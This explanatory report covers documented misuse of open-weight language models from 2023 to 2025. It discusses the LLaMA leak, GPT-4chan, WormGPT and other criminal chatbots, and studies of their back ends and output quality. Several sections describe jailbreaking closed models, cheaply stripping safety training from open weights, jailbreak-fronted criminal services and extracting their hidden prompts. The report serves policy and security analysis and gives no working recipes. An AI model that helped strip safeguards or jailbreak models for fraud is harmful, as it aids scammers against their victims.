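# Observed misuse following major open-weight language model releases, 2023 to 2025

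## What open weights are and how misuse of them comes to light

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run, alter and pass on. Examples include Meta's Llama models, many of the French company Mistral's models, and DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Closed models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, stay on servers that the developer or a licensed host controls. People can use them only through a service, whose operator can log their activity and block them.

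Capable open-weight models became widely available in March 2023, when the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked. The most serious worry was catastrophic misuse, meaning deliberate use that causes mass casualties or lasting damage to essential services. Since the leak, security companies, journalists and researchers have reported criminals, propagandists and military researchers using open-weight models. They disagree about how much harm followed and whether open release contributed much to it. Much of the disagreement arises because a person who runs a downloaded model at home leaves very little evidence for an outsider to find.

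### What a download hands over

A language model computes its reply to a prompt by arithmetic, and the weights are the numbers used in that arithmetic. The developer sets them through training, which adjusts them over a very large number of examples until the output is close to what the developer wants. At two bytes per weight, a model with six billion weights is a file of about 12 gigabytes. Anyone with the file, a suitable computer and some free software can run the model without an account or an internet connection.

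In a 2024 report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) described the effects of publishing such a file. People can customise the model, for instance by fine-tuning it, which means briefly training it further on new examples. This takes far less money and skill than building a model from scratch. People can also run the model on their own or rented machines without sending their data to the developer, which matters in healthcare and finance. The developer can no longer control or monitor the users.

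A developer cannot recall open weights once people have downloaded them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Hugging Face can take down a model's page, but that does not delete the copies people already have. Mistral went further and released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

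Developers try to stop their models from helping with harm through safety training, filters, monitoring and account bans. Monitoring and bans only work when people use the model through a service, and a person who runs it privately can leave out the filter. Safety training can also be removed. Casper and colleagues estimate that even a model that resists thousands of steps of retraining may lose its safeguards within minutes, for tens of dollars. An uncensored model is one that does not refuse harmful requests, because somebody removed the refusals or never trained them in. Users of closed models can try a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks are a weaker tool because the developer can block one the day after discovering it.

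### Closed, hosted and self-hosted

Providers can observe some use of open-weight models. Many people who use DeepSeek-R1 have never downloaded it and instead use DeepSeek's own app or the website of another company that runs the model for customers. A model offered this way is a hosted open model, and its host can log and block users much as OpenAI can. A host's ban is easier to get around, however, because the banned user can move to another host or download the weights and self-host the model, which means running it on hardware the user controls, where no outside provider sees the use.

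A customer who installs a model on a rented server is self-hosting, and the rental company ordinarily knows who is paying but not what the prompts contain. NTIA observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, so takedown requests and other legal pressure can reach them more easily than a small model on a laptop.

It can also be hard to tell from outside which kind of model a person is using. Criminals sell chatbots under invented brand names, and the underlying model may be a self-hosted open model or a jailbroken closed one. A report of a new criminal chatbot is not evidence about open weights until someone identifies the underlying model.

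### Four claims inside one phishing case

Suppose a fraudster, Dan, downloads an uncensored open-weight model and has it write an email that pretends to be from a hospital's payroll office and asks staff to confirm their bank details on a form. He sends it to 2,000 people. A nurse fills in the form and loses a month's salary. A newspaper that reports this as "open AI model robs nurse" makes four separate claims.

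1. A harmful model is available. Anyone can download the model, and on request it writes a convincing payroll email. A researcher could establish this in an afternoon, and it would be true if Dan had never existed.
2. A malicious person used it. Dan, and not merely somebody who might have done so, wrote his email with this model.
3. The use caused harm. The nurse lost her money because she believed the email that the model wrote, and not because Dan had already bought her password elsewhere.
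4. The harm would not have happened without open weights. If Dan had had no such model, he would not have jailbroken a closed chatbot, copied an old phishing template or written the three sentences himself, and the nurse would still have her salary.

Each claim needs evidence that the one before it does not supply. Researchers mostly produce evidence of availability, often as a proof of concept, which shows that an attack is possible but not that anyone has carried it out. The claim about what would have happened if Dan had no model is the hardest to support because nobody can observe it, though indirect evidence can help. The claim is stronger if a closed provider had banned Dan the week before, or if his earlier emails in clumsy English had fooled nobody. It is much weaker if he had been stealing salaries at the same rate since 2019.

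Researchers call the improvement in Dan's abilities uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do harm compared with the other tools available. The corresponding measure for a whole release is marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what closed models, search engines and existing tools already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and Bommasani, 2024) presents a framework for assessing marginal risk and finds that existing research was insufficient to characterise it for open models across several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons.

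NTIA adopted the same idea and added a comparison with the open weights already in circulation. This is sensible for a regulator, who can only restrict weights that have not been released, but it can miss cumulative change. Ten similar releases in a row may each add almost nothing to the one before, even if the ten together change a good deal. NTIA warns against reading the test as permission to distribute an unsafe model because equally unsafe ones exist.

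### Where the evidence comes from

Companies that run models as a service have the most detailed records of misuse. OpenAI began offering GPT-3, a closed model, to outside developers in June 2020. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had by then detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse it. Staff had built their detection around the misuse they expected, mainly political disinformation and malware. They also found people advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies, which had received much less attention in their risk assessments.

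Provider logs record prompts and replies but not their consequences, and a request for a polite payroll reminder looks the same whether it comes from a fraudster or a payroll office. Providers also find mainly the misuse they search for, and they choose which cases to publish. They can still count the abusers they catch, but nobody can do that for self-hosted models. Even if equal numbers of fraudsters used closed and self-hosted models, far more of the published cases would involve closed models, so raw case counts are weak evidence of which kind criminals prefer.

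Investigators of self-hosted use depend on the traces it leaves. Malware analysts take apart malicious programs recovered from victims' machines. If a program calls a language model while it runs, its code may contain the model's name and the prompt, but code that a criminal wrote with a model's help usually contains no record of that help.

Ordinary machine-written text is also hard to identify reliably. In November 2019, OpenAI released a detector that recognised about 95% of the text written by its largest GPT-2 model, but judged it too inaccurate to rely on alone. Suppose such a detector also wrongly flags 5% of human writing, and one email in a hundred is machine-written. Out of 10,000 emails, it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five in six flags would be false. Even a correct flag would not show which model wrote the email. De Gregorio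 (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, argues that attacks are similarly hard to trace because the user can switch off any watermark and the activity goes unrecorded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists tools for tracing harmful models in circulation as a research priority.

Forum posts are easy to monitor and show what criminals say they want, what sellers advertise and what buyers complain about, but sellers exaggerate and careful people do not post. Leaked prompts can help identify a product. A criminal chatbot usually runs on hidden instructions, and a researcher posing as a customer can sometimes get it to repeat them. This may expose the back end, but it does not show what customers did with the chatbot. Researchers also scan the internet by sending requests to large numbers of addresses and noting which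 ones answer as model servers. These scans find machines whose owners forgot to restrict access. They miss models run on a personal laptop, and they rarely reveal what a server's owner wants it for.

A prosecution can connect a model to the harm done with it. Police who seize Dan's laptop may find the model file, the chat history and the emails he sent, and the bank can show how much the nurse lost. Such cases arrive late and cover only the people whom police catch. Prosecutors also have to prove the fraud, not who or what wrote the email, so the court papers may never mention a model. Even a complete case file leaves open what Dan would have done without one.

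### GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-4chan

OpenAI was the first large developer to look systematically for misuse of an open-weight language model. When it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it feared people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. It released the others in May, August and November, ending with the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. Meanwhile, its staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns.

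In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported finding no large-scale misuse of GPT-2 and nobody clearly sharing malicious code. They attributed the discussion of misuse that they saw to press attention, and it had declined by May. The people involved showed little understanding of machine learning, though a few announced explicit plans. As a proof of concept, partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist positions and generated synthetic propaganda for each.

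With the final release of GPT-2, OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The careful wording was warranted because its monitoring had limits. Forum monitoring picks up amateurs who organise in public, but Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that it could miss states and sophisticated criminal groups, and they knew of several governments experimenting with language models. The model's weakness also partly explains the lack of strong evidence, since getting consistently convincing messages out of GPT-2 still took a lot of human supervision. Three years later, an article in the online AI magazine The Gradient (2022) stated without qualification that nobody had ended up causing harm with GPT-2, which is more than OpenAI's monitoring could establish.

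In 2021, EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, released GPT-J, an open counterpart to the closed GPT-3, with six billion parameters. InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021) reported that it performed about as well as a GPT-3 model of similar size, and EleutherAI's *GPT-J* page calls it the largest publicly available GPT-3-style model at its release. GPT-J was later reported to be the model behind WormGPT, a chatbot on sale to criminals in 2023.

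The best-documented early misuse of GPT-J was a stunt by Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a large YouTube channel. He fine-tuned the model on posts from /pol/, a 4chan message board where racist and antisemitic views are common, and revealed in June 2022 that he had used it to run bots on the same board. The bots wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, and The Next Web reported that on one day they accounted for over a tenth of all posts on the board. Users grew suspicious because of the volume, and the other details are known because Kilcher made a video about it. Someone who posted less and didn't publicize it might well have escaped notice.

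In the dispute that followed, the two sides addressed different questions, as the phishing example helps show. Kilcher asked his critics for an actual or likely instance of harm that nobody could cause with GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple text-matching rule. He was asking for evidence of harm and evidence that it depended on his model. An article in The Gradient replied that GPT-4chan, as Kilcher called it, came ready-made for hate speech and so saved work for anyone building such a bot. It likened his demand to publishing a malware kit and pointing out days later that nothing bad had happened yet. That is a fair argument about availability and some uplift, but it does not provide the instance Kilcher asked for. Another critic, the researcher Anna Rogers, argued that the damage from such posts accumulates in the people who read them. Harm of that kind would not show up through any of the usual channels.

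Hugging Face first restricted access to GPT-4chan and then disabled it. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere. An article in The Gradient said the downloaders were clearly not academics planning to do research. That may be true, but the download count doesn't show why people downloaded the model.

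## The LLaMA leak of March 2023 and the predictions it prompted

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights under a noncommercial licence to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, and planned to approve them case by case to prevent misuse (Meta, *Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). According to The New York Times (2023), Meta's legal and policy teams had argued internally against an open release because people with bad intentions might get powerful technology and Meta might be blamed. Meta gave 4,000 outside researchers access to the model and soon had more than 100,000 requests for access.

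The restriction lasted a week. A torrent (a BitTorrent download) of the model appeared on 4chan on 3 March, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, described what happened next in an interview transcript he published under the name shawwn (2023). While the torrent was downloading, he noticed that the leaker had accidentally left in the download link Meta had sent them. The link still worked, so he told everyone about it. Meta shut it off within two hours. Presser then spent 90 minutes copying the files to a hosting service that charges nothing for outgoing data, and he assumed that thousands of people got the model from there.

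Other users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that someone had asked Meta, through its GitHub page, to add the torrent link. A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had tried to get around the approval process but that the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported that the company would continue open research.

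### From leaked weights to a working chatbot

The leaked model was awkward to use at first. It had been trained only to continue text, so a user who wanted an explanation of relativity had to type the beginning of one and let the model finish it. Many early users complained on Twitter that the output was terrible. Presser blamed Meta's default settings, changed them, and found the model close to GPT-3.

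Hardware was the other obstacle. Even the smallest LLaMA took up about 14 gigabytes. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program that stores each weight in four bits, a quarter of the original space, with some loss of precision. That shrank the smallest model to 4 gigabytes and the next one to just under 8. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) described running both on his laptop. He had expected it to be years before he could run a model of that class on his own hardware. Within three days other people had the smallest model working on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, at ten seconds per token (a word or piece of a word), and on a phone at 26 seconds per token. In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, Willison (2023)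 also recorded the release of an installer that needed only two short commands.

On 13 March a Stanford group published *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), which added the instruction training that LLaMA lacked. The group started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and had text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model, generate 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on the results, which took three hours on eight data-centre chips and cost less than another $100. The five student authors compared the two models' outputs blind, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to text-davinci-003's 89. The test covered everyday requests such as writing emails, so it does not show that the models were equal in general, and the group thought that Alpaca made things up more often. Alpaca followed instructions but was not quite a home-made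 ChatGPT, which Presser had guessed a week earlier might take up to two years.

The group knew that publishing the recipe would also help bad actors, but judged the benefit to research greater. Its public demo had a content filter and a watermark, but these would not apply to copies people trained themselves. On 21 March the group closed the demo, citing hosting costs and the inadequate filter. The code and data stayed online, so people could still build an unfiltered version. By 2 April more than 2,400 people had made their own copies of the code, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023).

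### Is writing the hard part of a scam?

After LLaMA leaked, cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish tweeted, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts," which The Verge quoted. He called open-sourcing such models a terrible idea. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, he said the leak had been predictable because Meta had given thousands of researchers access.

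In *The LLaMA is out of the bag* (2023), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agreed with him about the leak but disagreed about the consequences. They pointed out that GPT-J and other slightly weaker models had been available for years, and they knew of no documented malicious use apart from one research study. (GPT-4chan might be another case, depending on whether a stunt counts as malicious.) Plenty of other misuse had come to light, such as students cheating on homework and bots swamping a science fiction magazine with submissions, so they thought malicious use would have surfaced too if it had occurred.

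They reasoned that lies and spam were already easy to produce, and that the hard part was getting people to believe the lies or finding the few who would fall for the spam. They cited a paper by Cormac Herley, who argued that scammers deliberately write implausible emails to put off everyone except the most gullible. They later added an objection from Jenna Burrell, who had done fieldwork on Nigerian scammers and found that their stories had become more plausible over time, and conceded that this was a compelling reason not to rely on Herley. This weakens their argument about spam, because a scammer who wants to be plausible has some use for better writing, but it doesn't affect their argument about propaganda.

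In *LLMs and Phishing*, an essay of April 2023, the security specialist Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan accepted Herley's account but drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that the first email takes little effort and most of the work in a scam is the weeks of conversation that follow, which a chatbot can do. With models like LLaMA running on laptops, they wrote, one scammer could now run hundreds or thousands of scams in parallel. Narayanan and Kapoor held a similar view, that personalised conversation was probably the biggest threat from language models in fraud and disinformation, a much bigger one than cheaper messages.

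Unlike the other predictions, their post proposed a test. They wrote that people should rethink the risk if reports of malicious use stayed conspicuously absent over "the next few months". Their colleague Matthew Salganik asked whether malicious use might just be hard to detect. He compared it to wildlife biology, where some species are harder to spot than others and biologists give extra weight to the sightings they do get. They replied that this was possible in theory but implausible. Software that detects machine-written text is unreliable on a single message, they argued, but much better at estimating how much there is in a large collection, and a criminal who took enough trouble to evade it might find it cheaper to write the text by hand.

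The statistical half of that answer is right, within limits. If a share *p* of all emails is machine-written, a detector with a 95% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flags a share *f* = 0.05 + 0.9*p*, so an analyst can calculate *p* = (*f* − 0.05)/0.9. With 590 flags in 10,000 emails, *p* is 1%. But the analyst has to know the error rates precisely. If the detector really flags 6% of human emails, the same formula gives 1.1% machine writing in a mailbox that contains none. The analyst also needs access to the mailbox, which outsiders do not have. Even a correct total would include the honest payroll office along with the fraudster, so it would not answer Salganik's question about malicious use.

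### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They feared that people would use LLaMA for spam, fraud, malware, harassment and obscene material involving children. They reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note from a supposed son begging for money while LLaMA wrote it, which is evidence that the capability was available. Their two examples of actual use of LLaMA were people generating Tinder messages and Stanford's withdrawal of Alpaca, neither of which is a crime. Their examples of language models assisting malware, phishing and financial fraud all involved ChatGPT, though they argued that OpenAI could at least respond by updating and controlling its model.

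The senators wanted answers by 15 June. Their most useful question was what Meta had done to track LLaMA's use in fraud and spam on its own platforms, since only Meta could look there. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat about the letter, but reaffirmed an "open science-based approach" at a company meeting. About a week later, VentureBeat relayed a report that Meta was preparing a commercially usable successor. Meta released Llama 2 that summer.

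### What people did with LLaMA in 2023

The first documented uses were crude. In March, Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer, connected LLaMA to the chat service Discord as a bot named BasedGPT, and more than 350 people joined the server. Vice's *People Used Facebook's Leaked AI to Create a 'Based' Chatbot* described the bot ranking ethnic groups from worst to best and failing to say who won the Second World War. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Ortega maintained that he had downloaded the model legitimately. If so, this well-publicised misuse did not depend on the leak. Users on the same server tried using the bot to write Tinder messages, which they had to paste in by hand. Vice got better results from GPT-4, according to its article *People Trying to Use Facebook's Leaked AI to Improve Their Tinder Matches*.

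Sexual role-play was the most substantial use. In June The Washington Post reported on Allie, a LLaMA chatbot playing an 18-year-old that would act out rape and abuse fantasies. Maggie Harrison Dupré summarised the story in *People Are Using Meta's New AI to Make Graphic Sexbots*. Her article is the only report behind *Incident 578* in the AI Incident Database, so the three accounts are one piece of evidence.

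*Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions* (Weiss and Sternlicht, January 2024) provided much better evidence, based on interviews with 18 developers and founders. Most of those building uncensored bots said Llama models had been integral to their work, and one called the leak "pivotal". Chub AI, the site with the most graphic material, offered more than 500 role-play scenarios involving child sexual exploitation. It had launched its own chat service on Llama 2 in July 2023, and its founder put annual revenue at over $1 million. Both senators said the findings confirmed their warnings.

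Of the uses in 2023, this one comes closest to showing that open weights made a difference. Smaller companies had been building erotic bots on OpenAI's models and losing access when OpenAI caught them, and Chub's homepage invited people whom OpenAI had banned. But Chub's chat service ran on a model that Meta had released on purpose, and the founder of a rival site thought GPT-4 was the best model for companions if prompted correctly. It is also disputed whether anyone was harmed. The scenarios were text, and the legal scholars whom Weiss and Sternlicht consulted thought they were probably lawful. A criminologist feared that the scenarios would lead some users towards real abuse, and a psychiatrist thought they might protect children by giving users a substitute, but neither had data.

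There seems to be no public report from 2023 that ties a particular phishing, spam or disinformation campaign to LLaMA.

### Why before and after tell so little

The leak was a poor natural experiment because other models came out around the same time, and there was no similar group without access to compare against. ChatGPT had been public since November 2022, GPT-4 came out on 14 March, the day after Alpaca, and Google released Bard the same month. Criminals everywhere gained access to all of them within a few months. According to Schneier and Raghavan, users jailbroke ChatGPT and GPT-4 within minutes of release, so safeguards did not keep the closed models out of reach. If phishing had doubled that spring, nobody could have said how much of the rise was due to LLaMA. A flat trend would have been weak evidence that none of these models had a large effect.

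Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI lab, told VentureBeat in June that withholding LLaMA would have made little difference, because a research institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had since released Falcon, which he considered even better. His argument is reasonable for June but weaker for the three months before Falcon, when hobbyists worked out how to shrink and retrain LLaMA and published the methods.

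### Which predictions could have failed

Ladish gave no date, quantity or baseline, and people already received loads of phishing emails, so no observation could have contradicted him. If he meant a noticeable surge attributable to LLaMA, nobody had shown one by the end of 2023. Willison listed spam, romance scams and automated radicalisation among the possible harmful uses of such models, and they were already possible when he wrote. The senators wrote that it was "easy to imagine" spammers adopting LLaMA, which is an even weaker claim. They deserve some credit for naming obscene material involving children, though it was one item on a long list.

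Schneier and Raghavan made a claim about the present that people could check. A laptop generating ten tokens a second can write a thousand replies of 100 tokens each in under three hours, so speed was no obstacle. Keeping up a convincing romance for weeks is much harder, and Ortega had said that nobody could hold a conversation with his bot. Fine-tuned versions were better, but no one documented a scam of this kind that used LLaMA in 2023, so the claim was probably premature.

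The boldest forecast came from a sceptic, Vipul Ved Prakash, an AI company founder who had helped build a widely used anti-spam system. He told VentureBeat that spammers would not use LLaMA or any other language model, because cheaper methods existed. The forecast was bold because a single counterexample would disprove it. If search-engine spam counts, it was already wrong, since Narayanan and Kapoor had listed such spam in March among the known misuses of language models.

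Of those who made predictions, only Narayanan and Kapoor set a time limit and said what should follow from the result. They defined malicious use as use meant to harm the recipient, and LLaMA passed their test under that definition. The role-play sites fall outside it because their users asked for the content, so the test did not cover the main misuse that appeared.

How much the pass should change anyone's mind depends on the answer to Salganik's question. Suppose that in March 2023 a reader gave even odds that criminals would be using LLaMA on a serious scale within six months. Six months without reports of such use should lower that estimate from 50% to about 9% if the use had a 90% chance of coming to light, but only to 47% if it had a 10% chance. The 10% figure is probably closer for scams sent in private messages and written on a laptop that no provider can monitor. In any case, reports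 about open models in general appeared within six months. That summer, criminals were advertising WormGPT, reportedly built on GPT-J, which Narayanan and Kapoor had cited as harmless so far.

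## Criminal chatbots sold from 2023 onward and the models behind them

WormGPT was one of the first chatbots sold openly to criminals. Its maker, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer who called himself Last, announced it in March 2023 and began selling it in June. He made the announcement on Hack Forums, a large English-language forum with a busy trade in hacking tools, and offered WormGPT as an alternative to ChatGPT that would help with "all sorts of illegal stuff". *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) gives the price as €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, with a private installation for about €5,000.

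WormGPT's developer, known as Last, told the news site Krebs on Security (2023) that the chatbot had run on GPT-J since its launch and that about 200 people had paid for it. EleutherAI had released GPT-J without training it to refuse anything, so he had no safeguards to remove. According to the security company SOCRadar, he claimed to have trained the model further on malware code, accounts of software exploits and phishing templates. Nobody outside the project seems to have checked this. He said that WormGPT had "no difference from any other uncensored AI or even chatgpt with jailbreaks", apart from its large dataset.

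The email security company SlashNext had WormGPT write an email pressing an employee to pay a fake invoice, and called the results "unsettling". Two commenters on the Krebs on Security article thought the email had all the usual warning signs. By then Last was trying to make the product respectable. He told the site that WormGPT now blocked requests about ransomware, financial crime, kidnapping and several other subjects, but he was still telling forum users that it would write malware that antivirus programs missed.

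He could add such restrictions because most customers rented access to the model and never received a copy. They lost that access when he closed the service on 8 August 2023, though anyone could still download GPT-J. Krebs on Security had published his name the same day, and the sellers blamed the closure on media attention.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) quotes what appears to be the farewell message from WormGPT's sellers. The paper omits the product's name and dates the message to the second quarter of 2024, which is too late for WormGPT's closure, but the sellers mention GPT-J and make the same complaint about the press. They call their product "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and say people could get equal or better results from a jailbroken ChatGPT, or run GPT-J themselves. Sellers who fear prosecution have a reason to play down what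 they sold, but Last had said much the same while WormGPT was on sale, when it could have driven customers away.

FraudGPT had appeared on criminal marketplaces and Telegram by 22 July 2023. The Hacker News' *New AI Tool 'FraudGPT' Emerges, Tailored for Sophisticated Attacks* lists the prices as $200 a month, $1,000 for six months and $1,700 a year. The seller, who used the name CanadianKingpin, advertised it for targeted phishing emails, tools for breaking into accounts and software, and payment-card fraud. The security company Netenrich published the first report on it, based on the seller's promotional material. The Decoder's *FraudGPT can write phishing emails and develop malware* reports that the seller also claimed more than 3,000 sales on underground platforms, which may include products other than FraudGPT. Nobody has publicly identified the model behind FraudGPT, and some buyers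 doubted that there was one.

### Trying to buy them

The best evidence on these products comes from researchers at Indiana University Bloomington. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) coined the name "Malla" for malicious services built on language models, in a paper of the same name. They searched nine underground marketplaces and forums with 145 keywords and collected 13,353 listings from 30 November 2022 to 12 October 2023. After filtering these with GPT-4 and checking the results by hand, they had 25 listings for 14 services. One vendor had posted 11 of the 25. The market was tiny, though the number of listings rose from two to 12 during July and August 2023, just after WormGPT became famous.

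The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, two as free trial copies and seven by paying. They also paid for WormGPT and FraudGPT, the two most notorious criminal chatbots, and for BlackhatGPT, but never received access to any of the three. The seller of DarkBERT grew suspicious of their questions and refused to deal with them. Other forum users reported being cheated over WormGPT, FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD.

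Lin and colleagues also traced payments to two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used. They counted 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023, the last of them five weeks after WormGPT had closed, and put the revenue at $28,325. They appear to have overvalued the bitcoin and undervalued the ether, another cryptocurrency. Their total includes $26,783 for 0.2414 bitcoin, or about $111,000 per bitcoin, but bitcoin traded at roughly $25,000 to $30,000 in those weeks. The other $1,542 is for 57 ether payments, an average of $27, which is less than half the cheapest monthly fee. At the market prices of the time, the average ether payment was around $75, which fits the monthly fee, and all the coins together were worth about $10,000 to $12,000.

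Even the higher figure would be a modest return for a product with several developers and worldwide press coverage.

### Which models they ran on

To identify the back ends, Lin and colleagues read the source code of some services and monitored the network traffic of others. The back ends of three services remained uncertain, so the researchers trained a classifier to recognise models by their output, using more than 15,000 responses from six candidate models. Its precision and recall were both 0.87. The classifier could only output one of the six candidates, even if a service used a different model, but its results matched the services' own claims and clues in their traffic.

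Trend Micro's *Back to the Hype* reports that a web address was visible in a demonstration video published by the seller of BlackhatGPT. When Trend Micro's researchers connected to that address, they found an interface that sent a jailbreak to OpenAI's servers.

| Service | Listed price | Back end | Evidence | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | €109 a month | GPT-J | Maker's statements | Yes |
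| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | Project files, classifier | Yes |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | Network traffic | No |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak | Hosting page | No |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak | Network traffic, classifier | No |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI Davinci-003 | Source code | No |
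| DarkGPT | $0.78 per 50 messages | OpenAI Davinci-003 | Seller's claim, classifier | No |
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI Davinci-002 | Source code | No |
| BlackhatGPT | $199 a month | OpenAI model with a jailbreak | Trend Micro | No |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompt, model not named | Source code | Unknown |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompt, model not named | Source code | Unknown |
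| FraudGPT | €90 a month | Unknown | None | Unknown |
| DarkBERT | $90 a month | Unknown | None | Unknown |
| DarkBARD | $80 a month | Unknown | None | Unknown |

Seven of the 14 services ran on OpenAI's closed models and two on open weights. Lin and colleagues list five services as using an "uncensored" model, but only one of them, FreedomGPT, used a model that anyone could download. They call a model uncensored if it produces harmful content without any filtering, whoever controls it. They apply the label to Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, two older OpenAI models that people could reach only through the company's servers. They also apply it to EscapeGPT, although their own analysis suggests that it used a jailbroken GPT-3.5.

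The difference had practical effects on 4 January 2024, when OpenAI retired both Davinci models. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working, although OpenAI was only clearing out old products. FreedomGPT was still running in March. A company can withdraw a closed model from a criminal only if somebody there notices and acts. XXXGPT's seller kept a demonstration copy on Poe, a website for building and sharing chatbots, from July 2023 to at least March 2024, in breach of the site's rules.

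Lin and colleagues found another 198 free chatbots on Poe and a similar site called FlowGPT. Users had set these up to produce malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. Of these, 174 ran on GPT-3.5, six on GPT-4, 16 on Anthropic's Claude models and two on Pygmalion-13B, an open-weight model derived from Meta's LLaMA. The researchers reported the problem to both sites in late 2023, but about three-quarters of the chatbots were still available in March 2024.

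These counts cover only what people sold or shared in public. Someone who can run an uncensored model at home has little reason to buy access to one on Hack Forums, so the sample probably leaves out many of the criminals who use open weights most competently. It does show that sellers in 2023 mostly chose closed models as back ends, and the quality tests may explain why.

### How good the output was

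Lin and colleagues gave each of the nine services 31 malicious requests, three times each, taken from the sellers' own advertisements. For code, they checked whether the program would compile (meaning that a computer could at least run it) and whether VirusTotal, a site that scans files with many antivirus products, flagged it. The best service, EscapeGPT, produced code that compiled 67% of the time, and VirusTotal flagged none of it. XXXGPT's code compiled 5% of the time. Higher prices did not reliably mean better quality, as Evil-GPT, at $10, did better than BadGPT, at $120 a month, on almost every measure.

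Each of these programs was new, which made it easier to get past VirusTotal, because scanners work best on malware that somebody has already reported. Two security professionals reviewed 30 of the programs that got through and found that 26 did something malicious, such as deleting files or stealing browser cookies.

For a harder test, the researchers asked the services for programs that would exploit two known flaws in a call-centre system. They ran the 22 programs that compiled against a vulnerable copy of the system, and none worked. Some only printed a description of the flaw. The chatbots did better at textbook attacks, with seven of 39 programs succeeding against WebGoat, a deliberately insecure application for teaching.

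The emails were better. Every email from WolfGPT was readable by the researchers' measure, and two-thirds got past a commercial spam filter, perhaps because they were short and so contained few of the words that trigger it. No other service got more than 27% of its emails past the filter. The websites were mostly poor. EscapeGPT's always worked in a browser, but a third of the next best service's did.

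In these tests, the closed back ends generally performed better than the open ones. Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 produced compilable code in more than half of their attempts, compared with 47% for Pygmalion-13B and 17% for Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored. Neither of the two open models produced a working phishing site. These results reflect the models of autumn 2023, and open models have improved greatly since.

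The researchers also tested whether the text would fool people, using 83 American adults recruited online. Each participant saw a mix of legitimate emails, phishing emails from the criminal chatbots and phishing emails from before GPT-3.5, which people had presumably written. Participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' emails as phishing and 69% of the older ones. For websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. About three-quarters of the chatbots' emails urgently demanded account details or money, which made people suspicious, while most of the human fraudsters tried to start a conversation or get the reader to open an attachment.

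The test was artificial in some ways, since the researchers had removed sender addresses and links and the participants knew to look for phishing. They also suspected more than a third of the legitimate emails. A fraudster who edited the text or asked for something subtler would probably do better. Even so, participants recognized the chatbots' phishing emails more often than the older ones, which is hard to reconcile with SlashNext's account of "remarkably persuasive" emails.

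Finally, Lin and colleagues looked for the chatbots' output in real attacks and found none, but their search could easily have missed it. They searched for malicious programs by digital fingerprint, which changes completely if a single character changes, and a language model seldom writes the same program twice. For emails, they had only 71 real examples to compare. The study is strong evidence that harmful models were available and that people paid for them, but it does not identify any victims.

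### What forum users thought of them

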